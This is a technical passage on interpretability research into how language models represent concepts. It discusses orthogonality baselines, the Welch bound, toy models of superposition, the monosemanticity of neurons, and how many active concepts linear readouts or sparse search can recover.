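The emotion and nonsense controls had first appeared in a shorter post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, to which Park replied. Park pointed out that the plot of joy against sadness was made without estimating a vector for joy. Estimating one from the same word lists gave a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, ten times the standard deviation for random directions. Two equally long lists of random words would reach 0.22 only if they shared about 22% of their words. So joy and sadness are not orthogonal in Gemma. Their cosine is positive, as the hierarchy theory would predict for two concepts that both contain "emotion", whereas the critics had expected it to be negative.

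A reader of the longer post doubted that the figures could have looked any different. The list of animal words includes all the mammals, so mammals score high on both vectors by construction, and the nonsense categories work the same way. The reader also noticed that the code seems to draw the vertical axis as the mammal vector minus its component along the animal vector. This would make the plot's axes perpendicular for any data, even though the "mammal" and "animal" vectors overlap. So neither the figure nor its reproduction with nonsense categories is good evidence for or against the theorem.

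Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. The version of the hierarchy paper published in 2025 adds two baselines for its main test, which measures the cosine between a parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector. One baseline replaces the true parent with a randomly chosen category. The other shuffles the word vectors, so that "dog" might get the vector of "diamond". Park and colleagues ran the test once with all the words and once with a separate random 70% of the words for each category.

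| Word vectors | Parent | Cosine with all words | Cosine with 70% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | True | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Original | Random | Far from 0 | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled | True | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

Park and colleagues take the random-parent result as evidence that high dimensions alone don't explain the right angles. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial. If the child vector c and the random parent r are orthogonal, which is likely by chance, then (c − r) · r = −r · r, which can't be zero and gives a cosine of −0.71 when the vectors have equal length. The baseline is far from 0 because it compares c − r with r, the same unrelated vector that was subtracted.

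The shuffled vectors give a right angle when all the words are in use because the parent's list contains the child's list. Suppose the parent has N words with random vectors. The parent average has a dot product of about n/N with itself. Each child word makes up 1/N of the parent average, so the child average also has a dot product of about n/N with the parent average. Their difference is therefore nearly orthogonal to the parent average, whatever the words mean.

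Sampling 70% of the words separately for each category removes many of the child's words from the parent's list. For random vectors and a child with a third as many words as its parent, the same arithmetic gives a cosine of −0.19, which agrees with the observed −0.2. With the original vectors, the cosine stays near 0 because real animal words resemble one another, so it matters little which ones are sampled. Held-out words confirm this, since their scores are high with the original vectors and fall to near 0 after shuffling.

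The third row of the table is the strongest evidence against the critics because it shows that real categories, unlike nonsense ones, have directions that extend to new words. The right angle adds only that mammals score about as high on the animal vector as animals in general do.

### Overlaps that exceed chance

Shuffling also makes sibling categories nearly orthogonal. With the original vectors, mammal and bird have a substantial cosine, and across the noun hierarchy the cosines reflect how close two categories are in WordNet. Vectors for parent and child categories still overlap after shuffling because the categories share words. The clearest sign of meaning in this comparison is therefore that siblings are not orthogonal, so judging the vectors by orthogonality alone would favor the shuffled ones.

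Showing that an overlap exceeds the chance baseline does not establish its cause. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace these overlaps to simple word statistics. Words that are close together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often, and the effect falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. They computed word vectors from this rule alone, without a language model, and ran the parent–child test on them. The cosines were again close to 0 but not exactly 0.

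Their rule also predicts that the main axes along which the word vectors vary will come in an order that chance would not produce. Axes that separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, should come before those that separate narrower ones, such as birds and fish. Nava and Wyart checked this on many 15-word hierarchies, using vectors from Gemma and from word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from nearby words. Both matched the prediction much better than vectors with shuffled labels did. The hierarchy in Gemma's vectors is therefore real, but word statistics are enough to produce it, whether or not the model needs to control "animal" separately from "mammal or bird".

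Another control tests whether it matters which directions whitening rescales. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tried to carry concept directions from one language to another by whitening each language's space and rotating one onto the other. They repeated this with fake covariance matrices that had the same variances along random directions. Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat plain rotation in 50.3% of cases and fake whitening in 51.0%, so the real directions gave no measurable advantage. This is only weak evidence against the causal inner product, because neither version improved on plain rotation and the experiment measured transfer between languages rather than the angles between separable concepts.

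The same study did find a difference between concepts and chance in the word vectors themselves. In four models, Acharya and colleagues compared word pairs for concepts such as male⇒female with 1,000 random word pairs. The concept differences lay more along the directions in which the vocabulary varies most than the random differences did. Whitening shrinks these directions, which removes meaningless overlaps but can also hide a real departure from chance.

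### Languages as a test case

Languages overlap in spelling, vocabulary and history, so their attributes are correlated, and linguists can describe these correlations without using a model. *When Language Representations Interact* covers four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). Each pair of languages gives one contrast, such as English⇒French, for 28 in total. The study measured causal inner products between these contrasts and three other concepts in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

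The chance baseline is far from zero for some of these pairs. Suppose the eight languages have orthogonal vectors of equal length. English⇒French and English⇒German then have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract the English vector. Of the 378 pairs of contrasts, 168 share a language, and only the other 210 have a baseline near 0. In Qwen3-4B, which has 2,560 dimensions, random directions would give cosines of about 0.02.

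Most contrasts without a common language were nearly orthogonal. Whitening in many dimensions can produce this by itself, as acknowledged in the study, which therefore focuses on the exceptions. The larger overlaps followed known relationships between languages. Contrasts involving German, which capitalizes all nouns, also overlapped with capitalization, as some contrasts did in LLaMA-2. Some of the overlap may come from the word lists, since the same string can be a word in one language and a fragment of words in another. Comparing the results with those from random word lists would help separate such effects from knowledge about the languages.

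The study also reports that the four Germanic languages form a simplex roughly orthogonal to the vector for the whole family. This result is not very informative, because in the earlier controls nonsense categories also formed simplices, and shuffled words gave the same right angle whenever the family's word list contained the lists of its members. The distances inside the simplex are more informative, because languages that linguists consider more closely related also lie closer together.

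The best evidence of structured overlap comes from ordinary text, which wasn't used to define the directions. *When Language Representations Interact* compared passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias in Qwen3-4B. Directions for contrasts involving French or Spanish separated the two sets clearly, while male⇒female and German⇒English left them largely mixed. Italian⇒Portuguese separated them to some extent, although it involves neither French nor Spanish. A probe that distinguishes Italian from Portuguese would therefore also pick up part of the difference between French and Spanish.

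## The overlap forced when concepts outnumber dimensions

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to one another, but when concepts outnumber dimensions, no arrangement can make every pair exactly perpendicular. A short calculation gives the smallest possible total overlap, which is only slightly less than that of random directions.

### The smallest possible overlap

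Take N directions a_1, …, a_N of length 1 in n dimensions, and let the overlap of two directions be their dot product. Now fill in an n × n table S. The entry in row r and column s is a sum over all N directions, to which each direction contributes its coordinate r times its coordinate s. This table has three useful properties:

- The squares of all its entries add up to the sum of (a_i · a_j)² over all ordered pairs, including each direction paired with itself. Multiplying out the two sums gives the same terms.
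- Its diagonal entries add up to N, because the squared coordinates of each direction add up to 1.
- The squares of the n diagonal entries add up to at least N²/n, because n numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal.

The squared overlaps therefore total at least N²/n. Subtracting the N self-overlaps, which all equal 1, leaves

Σ (a_i · a_j)² over i ≠ j ≥ N²/n − N = N(N − n)/n.

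Shi and colleagues prove the same bound with eigenvalues. Dividing it by N(N − 1), the number of ordered pairs, gives a lower bound on the average squared overlap. The largest squared overlap is at least the average, so at least one pair has an overlap with absolute value √((N − n)/(n(N − 1))) or more, which is the Welch bound.

Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions holds 16,384 concepts, or four per dimension. The squared overlaps total at least 16,384 × 12,288 / 4,096 = 49,152. There are about 268 million ordered pairs, so the average square is at least about 0.00018, which corresponds to a typical overlap (its square root) of about 0.0135. Two directions with this overlap are 0.8 degrees from a right angle, so a researcher looking at one pair would call them orthogonal. But each concept overlaps with 16,383 others, and the squares of those overlaps add up to at least 3 on average, compared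 with 1 for the squared overlap of a direction with itself.

Random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space have a typical overlap of 1/√4,096 = 0.0156, and even the best arrangement reduces this by only 13%. As N grows, the bound rises toward 0.0156 but never reaches it. A thousand random directions have the same typical cosine as four million, so typical cosines are a poor guide to crowding.

The total also doesn't depend on how the overlap is distributed. Suppose we divide the 16,384 concepts into groups of four and give each group its own axis. Every concept then has an overlap of 1 with three others and 0 with the rest, so its squared overlaps again add up to 3. This arrangement has the same minimal total as one that spreads the overlap thinly over all pairs, even though no decoder can tell the four concepts in a group apart.

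The harm from overlap depends on how many concepts are active. If all 16,384 values vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, projecting h onto a_i gives z_i plus interference with an average variance of 3. When every concept has the same total overlap, the best linear readout divides the projection by 4, which reduces the average squared error from 3 to 0.75. Shi and colleagues show that no other choice of readout directions does better, because the total squared error of any linear readout is at least N − n. Linear readouts therefore capture only a quarter of the variance. If instead 100 concepts are active with value 1, and the overlaps have mixed signs, the interference is typically about √100 × 0.0135 = 0.135, which is usually small enough to tell an active concept from an inactive one.

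### How many directions fit within a tolerance

If every pair of directions may overlap by up to a fixed tolerance ε, the number of directions that fit in n dimensions grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues cited this as one reason to think networks could use superposition.

An n-dimensional space has room for N directions with no two overlapping by more than ε, as long as N is at most exp(nε²/4). This can be proved by picking the directions at random. Two random directions overlap by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−nε²/2). N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is below 1. Some choice of N directions must therefore have no such pair.

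In 4,096 dimensions, a tolerance of 0.1 allows at least 28,000 directions, and a tolerance of 0.2 allows at least 6 × 10¹⁷. Doubling the dimensions to 8,192 raises the figure for 0.1 to about 780 million. These numbers are consistent with the Welch bound because both tolerances are well above 0.0156. Below that level, the maximum number of directions falls quickly. By the Welch bound, a tolerance of 0.01 allows at most about 6,900 directions in 4,096 dimensions.

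At these counts, every pair of directions is guaranteed to overlap only slightly, but a decoder may still be unable to recover a sum of many directions. With 6 × 10¹⁷ concepts, each concept's squared overlaps with the others would add up to about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ on average. A layer could use this many directions only if almost all the concepts were inactive on any one input.

Numerical precision sets a separate limit, which applies to every decoder. If each of the 4,096 coordinates can take 256 distinguishable values, an activation carries at most 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 bits, so it can represent at most 32,768 yes/no concepts that combine freely. Sparsity relaxes this limit too, since specifying which 100 of 6 × 10¹⁷ concepts are active takes only about 5,400 bits.

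### The toy model of superposition

The packing argument shows that suitable directions exist, but training might not find them. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues looked for them in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network compresses N invented concepts into n dimensions and tries to get their values back:

1. Each value z_i is 0 with a probability called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
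2. The network computes h = z_1 a_1 + … + z_N a_N, which has only n coordinates.
3. It estimates z_i as ReLU(a_i · h + c_i), where c_i is a constant. The same vector a_i serves for representation and readout.
4. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance of the concept.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors a_i and the constants c_i to reduce the loss.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU. At every level of sparsity, it gave orthogonal directions to the n most important concepts and dropped the others, estimating each dropped value by its average.

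The ReLU version does the same when most concepts are active at once. Given five concepts of varying importance and two dimensions, it kept the two most important, at a right angle to each other. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The ReLU makes this possible by removing some of the interference. If concept i is active alone with value 1, the reading for another concept j before the ReLU is a_i · a_j + c_j, and the correct reading is 0. When the overlap a_i · a_j is negative and c_j is 0, the ReLU sets the reading to 0, so there is no error. A slightly negative c_j removes small positive overlaps, but it also lowers the reading when concept j is active. When concepts are very sparse, most nonempty inputs contain just one concept, so negative overlap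 causes little error.

The roles of sparsity and importance are easiest to see with two concepts in one dimension. Suppose each is present with value 1, independently and with probability p, and the second has importance I, which is at most 1, while the first has importance 1. The network could give the dimension to the first concept and always guess the average for the second, which costs I·p(1 − p). Or it could set a_1 = 1 and a_2 = −1. Both readings are then correct unless both concepts are present, in which case they cancel and both read 0. This costs (1 + I)p². Opposite directions are cheaper when

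p < I/(1 + 2I).

Two equally important concepts should share a single dimension if each is present less than a third of the time. If the second concept is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to one-twelfth. The best arrangement switches abruptly at the point where sharing and not sharing give equal loss, which Elhage and colleagues compare to a phase change in physics.

Storing two concepts in opposite directions works only with a nonlinear decoder. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout of either concept has an R² of 0.5 however rare the concepts are, while the R² of the ReLU decoder approaches 1 as they become rarer. A mediocre score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a concept is missing.

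Three equally important concepts in a plane can take directions 120 degrees apart. This arrangement attains both the bound on total overlap (1.5) and the Welch bound (0.5), so no three directions in a plane are better separated. In the earlier example, which used these directions, a ReLU recovered any one active concept exactly, but three equally active concepts still canceled out.

The triangle is worthwhile only if such inputs are rare. Suppose each concept is either present or absent, and is present with probability p. The triangle's expected squared error is then 1.5p²(1 + p). Dropping one concept and keeping the other two at a right angle gives an error of p(1 − p). The triangle has the smaller error when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05, its error is 0.004 compared with 0.048, or about one-twelfth as large.

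### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues measured how much of the space each concept gets by its dimensionality:

D_i = |a_i|⁴ / Σ_j (a_i · a_j)²

where |a_i| is the length of a_i and the sum includes j = i. A concept with a dimension to itself has D_i = 1. In an opposite pair, each has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and in the triangle each has 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. A concept in a regular pentagon overlaps by 0.31 with two neighbors and by −0.81 with the other two, which gives 2/5.

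These fractions add up to at most n. The sum in the denominator equals a_iᵀSa_i, where S is the table from the first calculation. If the directions span the space, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives D_i ≤ a_iᵀS⁻¹a_i. These bounds add up to the trace of S⁻¹S, which is n. The 16,384 concepts in 4,096 dimensions therefore average at most a quarter of a dimension each.

The main experiment had 400 equally important concepts and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the network had about half a dimension per learned concept, because it arranged most of these concepts in opposite pairs. At other levels of sparsity, the values of D_i clustered at 2/3 and 2/5, at 3/4 for tetrahedra, and at 3/8 for square antiprisms, which are twisted cubes.

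Many of these shapes were in separate orthogonal subspaces. For example, five concepts in three dimensions can form a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair along the axis perpendicular to it. Each concept in the triangle takes up 2/3 of a dimension and each concept in the pair takes up 1/2, for a total of 3. Concepts in the triangle don't interfere with those in the pair. Some concepts can therefore be at right angles even in a crowded layer, though here concepts in different groups are no more independent of each other than concepts in the same group.

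The shapes change when the concepts differ, for example in how often they occur. Elhage and colleagues started with five concepts arranged in a pentagon and made one gradually rarer. The other four moved into its space. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution became two pairs of opposite directions that left out the rare concept. Gradient descent often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so the team trained each network several times and kept the best result.

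### What later work changed

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the polygons were "too elegant to be true" and partly a product of their setup. Later results support this. They still find superposition in the toy model, but the particular shapes depend on the loss, the architecture and the data.

Shi and colleagues describe a variant by Scherlis and colleagues that uses a quadratic loss and tends to put many concepts in one large block instead of small polygons. It also has a different condition for sharing dimensions: the kurtosis of a concept's values must exceed 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the values' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Sparsity matters in this model because it raises the kurtosis. A yes/no concept, for example, meets the condition if it is present less than about 21% of the time.

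Overlap can also occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues cite a calculation by Tom McGrath for two important concepts that share one dimension in a model without the constants c_i. When both concepts are usually active, their vectors can become equal, so the network stores their sum and can't recover either one. The concepts then overlap completely, but this isn't superposition because the definition also requires that they be recoverable.

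Many current language models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, added this design to the toy model. They compared a single network with 20 dimensions to networks that split the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The more experts there were, the fewer concepts each dimension held, until there was about one per dimension. With two or more experts, the abrupt transitions also became mostly gradual.

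Two concepts stored in different experts can't interfere, which explains part of the difference. The fractions of a dimension still added up to about the total available, so the experts used their space just as fully. But the single network stored more concepts and reconstructed them better, so less superposition did not improve results on the training objective. The single network's advantage was largest over the networks with the fewest experts.

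The original experiments also drew most concepts independently. Correlated concepts produce different shapes, including clusters and circles.

### Overlap and loss in language models

Trained language models certainly have superposition in one narrow sense. LLaMA-2 stores a vector for each of its 32,000 input tokens in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If we treat "the token is *cat*" as a concept, and likewise for every other token, there are almost eight concepts per dimension. These concepts meet both halves of the definition, because their vectors overlap and a lookup table recovers the token exactly. But exactly one of them is active at a time, so a lookup table would work just as well if the vectors were 32,000 distinct points in a plane. It's much harder to show that a layer holds more than n concepts that can occur together.

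Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the toy model to suggest two possible reasons why language models' loss falls roughly as a power of their width. Under weak superposition, a network stores only the most frequent concepts, and the loss is the total frequency of the concepts it drops. This follows a power law only if the concept frequencies do. Under strong superposition, a network stores every concept and the loss comes from interference. The average squared overlap is about 1/n when N is much larger than n, so the loss should fall in proportion to 1/n for a wide range of concept frequencies.

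They then examined the last step of open language models, where every word in the vocabulary has a vector. The squared overlaps between these vectors fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the width. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as n to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width cuts it by a factor of about 1.9. The Chinchilla scaling law, an earlier fit of loss to model size and amount of data, implies an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are slightly below the predicted value of 1.

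The overlaps between word vectors are weak evidence that concepts are in superposition. These models have more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors have to overlap, and random vectors would also have an average squared overlap of 1/n. Tokens are also not the same as concepts. Fifteen yes/no concepts have 32,768 combinations, enough to give each of LLaMA-2's tokens a different one. The word vectors could then be sums of fifteen orthogonal directions, with no superposition of concepts, although real word vectors are surely more complicated than that.

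The exponent is better evidence because nothing in the architecture guarantees it, but strong superposition isn't the only possible explanation for it. A network that stored only the n most frequent concepts would also have a loss proportional to 1/n if the i-th most frequent concept occurred in proportion to 1/i². Wider models also usually have more layers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of width. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fits support a connection between superposition and scaling, but that its mechanism has not been established.

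### Neurons with one main job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had been wrong to explain mixed neurons by superposition. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

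The essay's most direct challenge to the toy model comes from image classifiers. InceptionV1, an early network that researchers had studied closely, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with more recent improvements in architecture, at the same size and on the same data, and found 99–100% of those neurons easy to interpret. Among versions of the improved network that differed 300-fold in size, the smaller ones used broader concepts instead of combining unrelated ones. For example, they had one neuron for cars where larger ones had several for different kinds of car. This can't happen in the basic toy model, because its concepts are independent of one another and no broader concept could stand in for two of them.

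Two studies from November 2026 suggest the same for language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single function or one that is far more important than the rest, although some do have several. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and to one about the fourth Gospel. These questions look unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases.

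These results are evidence against superposition among the neurons of a layer. If each concept has its own neuron, the concept directions in that layer are the coordinate axes, which are orthogonal. But these neurons are in the MLP layers, which have more dimensions than the residual stream that connects them. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer and 4,096 dimensions in the residual stream. If the vectors from a layer have equal length, the bound on total overlap implies that each vector's squared overlaps with the others add up to at least 2.5 on average.

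The same neurons can therefore be cleanly separated in the MLP layer and overlap after it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this pattern in models close to full capacity. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition in every layer would cause too much interference. Another argument is that a method for splitting a model's weights into separate components finds fewer working components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

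Overlapping vectors in the residual stream don't prove that it holds more concepts than dimensions, because several neurons may have the same function, or their vectors may be combinations of fewer concept directions. The number of facts a model stores doesn't prove it either. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, and that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. So a model can store a fact as a combination of concepts, just as the "John" neuron is used for two facts. Whether concepts outnumber dimensions then depends on whether "wrote the fourth Gospel" counts as a separate concept or as a combination of others.

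Clean neurons also don't guarantee the sparsity on which superposition relies. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model's experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as size increased, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold. The largest Gemma 3 has 21,504 neurons per layer, so an average layer adds about 4,600 neuron vectors for each token. That is almost as many as the 5,376 dimensions of the model's residual stream.

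## How many active concepts a linear readout can separate

The harm from overlapping directions depends on the method for reading the concepts as well as on k, the number of active ones.

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. *Linear representation* is the additive model, in which h is the sum of the vectors z_i a_i. *Linear access* means that a dot product recovers each value, so that b_i · h is within a tolerance ε of z_i for every concept i. Elhage and colleagues had written that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", because a neuron in the next layer can select a direction. But the neuron also responds to the other active concepts:

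b_i · h = z_i (b_i · a_i) + Σ z_j (b_i · a_j) over j ≠ i

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. For linear access, b_i · a_i must be close to 1 and the interference must stay below the tolerance. The number of dimensions needed depends heavily on whether these conditions must hold for every possible input or only for most.

### One readout for every input

Suppose the same readout directions must work for every input with at most k active concepts, whatever their values between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues show that about k² log N dimensions are enough. They use the same vector for a_i and b_i and set each of its n entries to 1/√n or −1/√n at random, which gives it length 1. If no two of these vectors overlap by more than ε/k, then k active concepts can shift a reading by at most k × ε/k = ε. Random vectors satisfy this condition at least half the time when

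n = (4 ln N + 2 ln 2) k²/ε².

For a million concepts and an error of up to 0.5, the formula gives about 22,700 dimensions when k = 10 and 2.27 million when k = 100. The second figure is more than the million dimensions needed to give every concept its own axis, without superposition. At a fixed k, doubling the dimensions roughly squares the number of concepts, so the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its dimensions.

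A cleverer choice of directions can't do much better. Garg and colleagues prove that every choice, including those with different vectors for a_i and b_i, needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(N/k) dimensions. The proof has four steps:

1. Put the dot products b_i · a_j in an N × N table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. The table's rank, which is its number of linearly independent rows, is at most n.
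2. By a theorem of Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has a high rank. If n is too small, every group of N/(4k + 1) concepts must therefore contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, implies that interfering pairs are then so common that some readout b_i picks up at least 2k other concepts.
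4. At least k of these shift the reading in the same direction. An input with exactly those k concepts active produces an error larger than ε.

Adding a threshold doesn't remove the quadratic growth. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for yes/no concepts when each readout only has to be above its threshold if the concept is present and below it otherwise. The bound also covers adding a constant to the readout and then applying a ReLU. These operations never reverse the order of two readings, so if the result separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it, a threshold on the original reading does too.

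### Searching for a sparse combination

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a vector with few nonzero entries from a small number of linear measurements. Its results apply here because the n coordinates of h are linear measurements of the N concept values. Many different sets of values produce the same h, and a standard method, basis pursuit, chooses the set whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With suitable directions, such as random ones, it exactly recovers every input with k active concepts from on the order of k log(N/k) dimensions. The number of dimensions needed is therefore nearly proportional to k rather than k².

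The three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane show the difference. When two of the concepts were active with value 1, the ReLU decoder returned 0.5 for each. The values that produce this activation are (1 + t, 1 + t, t) for any number t. If values can't be negative, t must be at least 0, so their sum, 2 + 3t, is smallest at t = 0, which gives the correct values (1, 1, 0). *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue as the three directions. A point in the plane determines any color that mixes at most two of them, but white, which mixes all three equally, lands on the same point as black.

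Do Ba, Indyk, Price and colleagues (2011) proved in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* that the order k log(N/k) can't be improved for methods that must also approximate vectors that are only roughly sparse, even if the measurements are chosen at random.

The same gap matters for probes trained on examples. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out that a flat boundary between "present" and "absent" in the space of concept values may no longer be flat after compression into fewer dimensions. A probe can then be perfect on the combinations of concepts it was trained on and fail on new ones. In their synthetic experiments, a sparse search given the true directions recovered new combinations almost perfectly at every size tested. For a million concepts with 100 active, they give 920 dimensions for sparse search and 20,000 for linear readout. These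 figures omit the constants in both formulas, so they illustrate growth rates and can't be used as design figures.

Sparse search has two drawbacks. It solves a new optimization problem for each input, which one layer of a network can't do in a single step. It also requires knowing the representation directions of all the concepts that might be active, but a researcher studying a trained model usually has to estimate them.

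### Typical inputs

The worst case in the quadratic bound occurs when all the overlaps shift a reading in the same direction. If the overlaps have random signs, they mostly cancel.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, uses this cancellation to show that about k log N dimensions are enough for a typical input. With random directions, the probability that a given reading is off by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−nε²/(2k)). Multiplying by N bounds the probability that any reading is that far off. Without noise, keeping this probability below δ takes

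n = (2k/ε²) ln(2N/δ).

For a million concepts, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 1,500 dimensions for k = 10 and 15,000 for k = 100. For a readout that works on every input, the figures were 22,700 and 2.27 million. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, 2020) had found the same two growth rates for sets of symbols that a computer stores as sums of long random vectors.

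Vompa's guarantee assumes that the directions are random and independent of which concepts are active and how strongly. The 1% is a probability over random draws of the directions, but a trained model has only one set, which training has shaped. Ivanitskiy and colleagues don't require random directions. They start with a fixed set whose overlaps are small and evenly spread, and make each concept active independently at random. Thresholds then identify the active concepts with high probability for k up to the order of n/log N. Activity must still be unrelated to the overlaps between directions.

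Language may well violate this condition. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together and can have similar directions, as Prieto and colleagues found for correlated concepts. The overlap helps when both concepts are present, but not when only one is, as in a text that describes Christmas in July.

The worst-case limit remains much stricter, even for the best-spread directions. In the earlier example of 16,384 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, suppose every pair has an overlap of exactly 0.0135 or −0.0135. With k concepts active, the readout can be as high as 0.0135k for an absent concept and as low as 1 − 0.0135(k − 1) for a present one. These ranges stay separate only if (2k − 1) × 0.0135 is below 1, so k can be at most 37. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that this calculation gives the exact limit for such arrangements, where they exist. With 100 concepts active,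 the worst readout for an absent concept would be 1.35, although typical interference is about 0.135.

For typical inputs, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, find the point at which random directions begin to work. If all concepts share one threshold, the readout goes from almost certainly making some error to almost certainly making none near

n = k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(N − k)))².

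The first square root comes from the most extreme reading among the active concepts, and the second from the most extreme among the inactive ones. The formula is exact only in the limit of large k and N/k. Li and colleagues also cite Donoho and Tanner's result that sparse search recovers a typical input with nonnegative values from about 2k ln(N/k) dimensions. The table below applies all four formulas to a million concepts.

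| Method and guarantee | Dimensions for k = 10 | Dimensions for k = 100 | Largest k in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout, every input, error below 0.5 (Garg and colleagues) | 22,700 | 2.27 million | 4 |
| Linear readout, typical input, error below 0.5, 1% failure (Vompa) | 1,500 | 15,000 | 26 |
| Linear readout with the best shared threshold, typical input (Li and colleagues) | 550 | 6,900 | about 60 |
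| Sparse search, typical input | 230 | 1,800 | about 250 |

The first two rows give widths that are sure to be enough, and the last two give approximate transition points.

Nobody knows the right k for a real layer. An average layer of the largest Gemma 3 model adds roughly 4,600 neuron vectors per token. If each vector stood for a separate concept, none of the four methods could separate them in the model's 5,376 dimensions.

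### Readable concepts at almost any angle

All the linear guarantees above depend on the dot products b_i · a_j. Each concept's readout direction must be nearly orthogonal to the other concepts' representation directions, but the representation directions don't have to be orthogonal to one another.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the concepts "cat" and "happy". Suppose a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. A text with a cat value of 1 and a happy value of 0.5 produces the activation (1.3, 0.4). Projecting it onto a_cat gives 1.3, which is too high. But the readout directions b_cat = (1, −0.75) and b_happy = (0, 1.25) recover both values exactly:

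b_cat · h = 1.3 − 0.3 = 1, and b_happy · h = 0.5.

This works because b_cat is orthogonal to a_happy and b_happy is orthogonal to a_cat. The readings don't interfere, even though the two readout directions are 127 degrees apart and a_cat and a_happy aren't at right angles either.

Unlike the angles between representation directions, these dot products don't depend on the coordinates. Moving every point (x, y) to (x + y, y) reduced the angle between the French and dog directions from 90 to 45 degrees. After the move, the readout directions are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and each still has a dot product of 1 with its own concept and 0 with the other.

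The directions of readable concepts can be much more extreme than this. Take N nearly orthogonal vectors c_i of length 1 that work for both representation and readout. Then add two dimensions, with axes u and v of length 1, and set

a_i = c_i + 10u, and b_i = c_i + 10v.

Since u and v are orthogonal to each other and to every c_i, the dot product b_i · a_j is still c_i · c_j, and every reading is as accurate as before. But the representation directions now have cosines of about 0.99 with one another, and so do the readout directions. Each concept's representation direction and its readout direction have a cosine of only 0.01. Garg and colleagues prove a general version in Proposition 9, in which u and v need only be nearly orthogonal to the other vectors.

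A researcher who compared these representation directions would find them all within about 8 degrees of each other and might conclude that the model had merged the concepts. Projecting an activation onto a_i would seem to confirm that conclusion, because the projection would mostly measure the total activity of all concepts.

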